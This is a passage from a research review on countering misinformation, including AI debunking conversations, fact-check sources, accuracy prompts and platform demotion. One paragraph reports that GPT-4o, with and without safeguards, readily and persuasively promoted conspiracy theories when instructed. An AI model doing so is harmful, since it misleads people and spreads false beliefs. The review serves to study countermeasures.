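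A third group in each study read a fixed list of the known facts. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the list lowered it by only about one point. Facts may do little to change a belief if they don't address the reader's own reasons for holding it. Republicans believed the conspiracies more strongly at the start, but neither study found reliable evidence that the conversation worked better for one party.

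The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump study, a gunman hid on one of Trump's properties. People who had gone through the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk study, a follow-up with 872 people found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan, though belief in conspiracies generally was 3.3 points lower.

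All these participants were paid to take surveys. According to the 2024 paper, most entrenched believers are unlikely to seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them. An honest debunker also shouldn't be able to talk people out of a belief that is supported by good evidence.

### When people know they are talking to an AI

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable sign that labeling a chatbot as an AI weakens its corrections, as it might if people distrust AI. The researchers described the same chatbot to some of the 955 participants as an AI and to others as an expert, and belief in conspiracies fell by about ten points. But only 45% of the expert group clearly wrote about a human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI, so many may not have accepted the description.

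Ballot and colleagues found that, when the subject was COVID-19, debunking by a chatbot lowered belief less if the chatbot was labelled as AI. Compared with an unrelated conversation, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 points when participants thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Participants also rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI.

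The gap may be overestimated because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and people who see through a cover story may be harder to persuade. However, those excluded had similar initial beliefs to the rest. The AI was still effective when people knew it was an AI. *Just the Facts*, which pools three experiments, also reports a drop of 10.7 points relative to controls among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average.

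Political distrust of a particular AI could be a bigger obstacle. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other political side. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

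After a debunking conversation without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warning reduced persuasion among members of both parties, whether or not the misconception matched their party's position. The true loss of persuasion may be somewhat more than 28%, because the experiment had no group without a debunking conversation. If agreement would have fallen by 0.2 points without a conversation, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.0 points, or about a third.

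People who saw the strongest warning also argued more with the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the warning gave people a reason to check the chatbot's arguments more carefully, and someone with no stake in the answer might have done the same.

The same skill can make people believe falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies about as readily and about as persuasively.

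A second conversation that corrected the false claims left belief 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its promotion of the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its debunking still lowered belief by 11.0. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. But somebody running a propaganda account would not tell the model to be accurate, and could choose one that complies.

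### Who delivers the correction

Partisans may distrust fact-checks from human experts more than those from an algorithm or a crowd. Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, varied whether a fact-check came from human experts, an AI or a consensus of users. Partisans judged a fact-check partly by whether it helped or hurt their party, but this bias was smaller when the source was an AI or other users.

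Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment summarised by the Institute for Public Relations. They showed 645 Americans a post with a falsehood about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a fact-check. People found the fact-check less credible when it corrected a negative falsehood about the other party, the kind that suits them. Attributing the fact-check to an AI or a crowd narrowed this gap, though people trusted human experts most overall.

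A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has become more willing to accept an unwelcome correction. Suppose people rate an expert's fact-check 5.5 out of 7 when they like its conclusion and 4.5 when they don't, and rate an AI's fact-check 4.6 and 4.5. The bias has almost gone, but only because people who like the conclusion find the AI less convincing. Both experiments also measured how credible people found the fact-check, and people can criticise unwelcome evidence but still change their beliefs because of it, as Kunda's coffee drinkers did.

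Community Notes on X are explanations written by users and shown publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reported an experiment with 1,810 Americans, balanced by party, in which people trusted these notes more than flags that gave no context. Weikmann and colleagues think this is probably because of the explanation rather than the crowd. *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks of claims about homelessness lowered confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones did.

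Results are inconsistent for people whose views the falsehood supports. In the Dutch experiment, the readers' notice worked best on opponents of immigration. Weikmann and colleagues contrast this with an American experiment by Jia and colleagues on written COVID-19 posts, in which notes from the community were particularly ineffective for conservatives. An algorithmic label worked well for conservatives when the falsehood matched their politics, while liberals responded to every kind of label. The most trusted source of a warning may therefore differ between countries and topics.

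Notes also don't seem to make corrected users post fewer falsehoods. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared accounts before and after a correction. Its estimates imply that the accounts' new posts drew about 55% fewer reposts in the first week (interval 16% to 76%), but there was no clear change over four weeks.

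Correction from one's own side should be harder to dismiss as a partisan attack. *The Misleading count* describes a device that shows viewers how many people on their own side have called a post misleading. In the American experiment, it lowered Democrats' stated likelihood of sharing misinformation by 0.23 SD and Republicans' by 0.17 SD. In Britain, a high count lowered it by 0.29 SD among Labour voters and 0.11 SD among Conservatives. Republicans and Conservatives were less likely to share the posts in the first place, so some of the difference could be a floor effect. These figures measure only stated likelihood of sharing, so they don't show whether the device changed beliefs.

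*Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes a study of 1,346 people that used deepfakes of Trump retracting his own false statements about wind energy. Some versions were serious and others satirical, and the article reports that the satirical ones can reduce false beliefs. A platform could hardly adopt this method, though, because it requires fabricating a politician's statements.

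### Paying or reminding people to be accurate

If people believe convenient falsehoods because they don't care enough about accuracy, paying them for correct answers should help. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, tested this in four experiments with 3,364 Americans, who judged true and false political headlines. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Paying people instead to identify news that their political allies would like made their judgements less accurate.

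The improvement came mainly from a 0.47 SD rise in belief in true news that favoured the other party. Payment did much less to make people reject falsehoods that suited them. The result is therefore better evidence that payment could help partisans who reject genuine footage than that it could help those who accept a fake.

*Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports the less hopeful result that paying people for correct judgments did not dislodge partisan beliefs. In its first study, 350 Americans read 20 short messages about politically charged research findings that few people would have heard of. The researchers had changed half the messages to contradict the real finding. Some participants received a flat fee of $1.50, while others could also earn ten cents for each message they judged correctly.

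Familiarity could explain why the two results differ. A Republican who has heard that a story flattering Democrats is true may admit it for money, but payment doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether the story is true. Fakes of new events are closer to the second experiment than the first. People also won't be paid to judge posts in their feeds, so these experiments are most useful for showing how much of a partisan's answer is sincere.

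Reminding people to think about accuracy takes much less effort. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their own experiments, with a total of 26,863 participants. A typical prompt might ask people to judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate before they see the rest. Prompts lowered people's intention to share false headlines by 10%, and the effect was similar for headlines about politics and COVID-19.

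*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* also reports a larger figure from the same experiments, a 72% increase in sharing discernment, which is the gap between how readily people share true and false headlines. The gap was small to begin with, so even a small change is a large percentage increase. If people would share 34% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, cutting the second figure by 10% lowers it to 27% and widens the gap from four points to seven, a 75% increase.

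Prompts worked less well on Republicans in samples from one online labour market, but this difference was not robust in more representative samples. These results by party don't separate falsehoods that fit a person's views from those that don't. A prompt also wouldn't stop someone who shares a fake to make a point, because that person isn't being careless about whether it is real.

### Acting on the post instead of the viewer

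Platforms can limit a falsehood's spread even among people who would ignore any label. They can remove a post, demote it in the feed so that fewer people see it, or add an extra step before someone shares it.

Like labels, demotion works only on fakes that the platform finds. If a platform found 16.5% of AI-made misinformation, the share that carried labels in Europe, and cut the views of those posts by 80%, total views of AI-made misinformation would fall by about 13%, assuming that every post had the same audience. Demotion would still keep some people from seeing a fake at all, whereas a label leaves viewers to decide what to believe. But it would not change the minds of people who had already seen the fake, and a politician's followers may still find it by visiting the politician's account directly.

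Demoting posts harms true content mainly through mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are fake, and a platform demotes whatever a detector flags. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine posts would catch 950 fakes but also flag 4,950 genuine posts. If the platform labelled posts instead, the genuine ones flagged by mistake would at least stay visible. Demoting everything made with AI would also reduce the reach of jokes, illustrations and true stories, so a platform would need somebody to judge which posts are false.

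Those judgements will look partisan to many people even if they are fair. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* that Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They argue that biased fact-checkers can't explain the difference, because notes need agreement across a diverse group of users. If so, even an impartial rule would demote more Republican posts, and people who already distrust platforms could take that as proof of bias.

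Removing a post prevents more exposure than demoting it but carries the same risks in a stronger form. It also prevents platforms from attaching an explanation, so people who saw the post may never learn what was wrong with it. They may take its removal as a sign that someone wanted to hide the truth. These objections are theoretical, and measuring the effects would require platforms to demote or remove posts at random and then survey the people who would have seen them.

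Friction still lets users decide whether to share a post. It should work best on people who share without thinking, and worst on those who want to post a picture they know is fake. It also slows the sharing of true posts unless the platform applies it only to suspected fakes. In an experiment by Grady and colleagues, making people click past a warning added little, though they measured belief two weeks later rather than sharing.

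Credentials on authentic media would mainly help when partisans reject real footage, and the evidence that they change beliefs is indirect. The closest test used "Verified" labels on true headlines. Those labels mark the claim itself as true, which is a stronger assurance than a signature on a photograph.

Signing genuine pictures would not stop people from believing an unsigned fake that suits them, unless most genuine pictures were signed and viewers came to expect it. Until then, a missing signature means little, and treating it as suspicious would penalise witnesses whose older phones can't sign pictures. People could also still strip signatures from pictures or put false captions on genuine ones.

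### The alternatives compared

| Measure | What it changes | Effect on people the falsehood suits | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check with reasons | Belief in the claim, and damage from fake scandals | Possibly larger on anti-immigration fakes, no clear difference on climate fakes | Fair on average, weak by political fit |
| Conversation with an AI | Belief, for up to two months | Works on believers, but less on those most attached to the theory | Strong for conspiracy theories, indirect for AI fakes |
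| AI or crowd as the source | How credible people find a correction | Smaller partisan gap, possibly without more acceptance | Limited and mostly about credibility |
| Community Notes | Trust in corrections, and sometimes belief | Better than other notices in one Dutch test, poor among conservatives in an American one | Mixed |
| Payment for accuracy | Mainly belief in true news that favours opponents | Little sign that they reject more falsehoods | Good, but conflicting on unfamiliar claims |
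| Accuracy prompts | Intention to share | Similar for both parties in representative samples, not separated by political fit | Strong for a small effect on sharing |
| Own-side "Misleading" count | Intention to share | Works on both sides, usually less on the right | Fair |
| Demotion and removal | How many people see the post | Doesn't depend on their agreement, but can't undo earlier exposure | Clear mechanism, little evidence on belief |
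| Friction | How easily people share | Probably weak on those who share fakes knowingly | Weak |
| Credentials on real media | Confidence that footage is genuine | Might counter rejection of real footage, unlikely to dislodge belief in a fake | Indirect |
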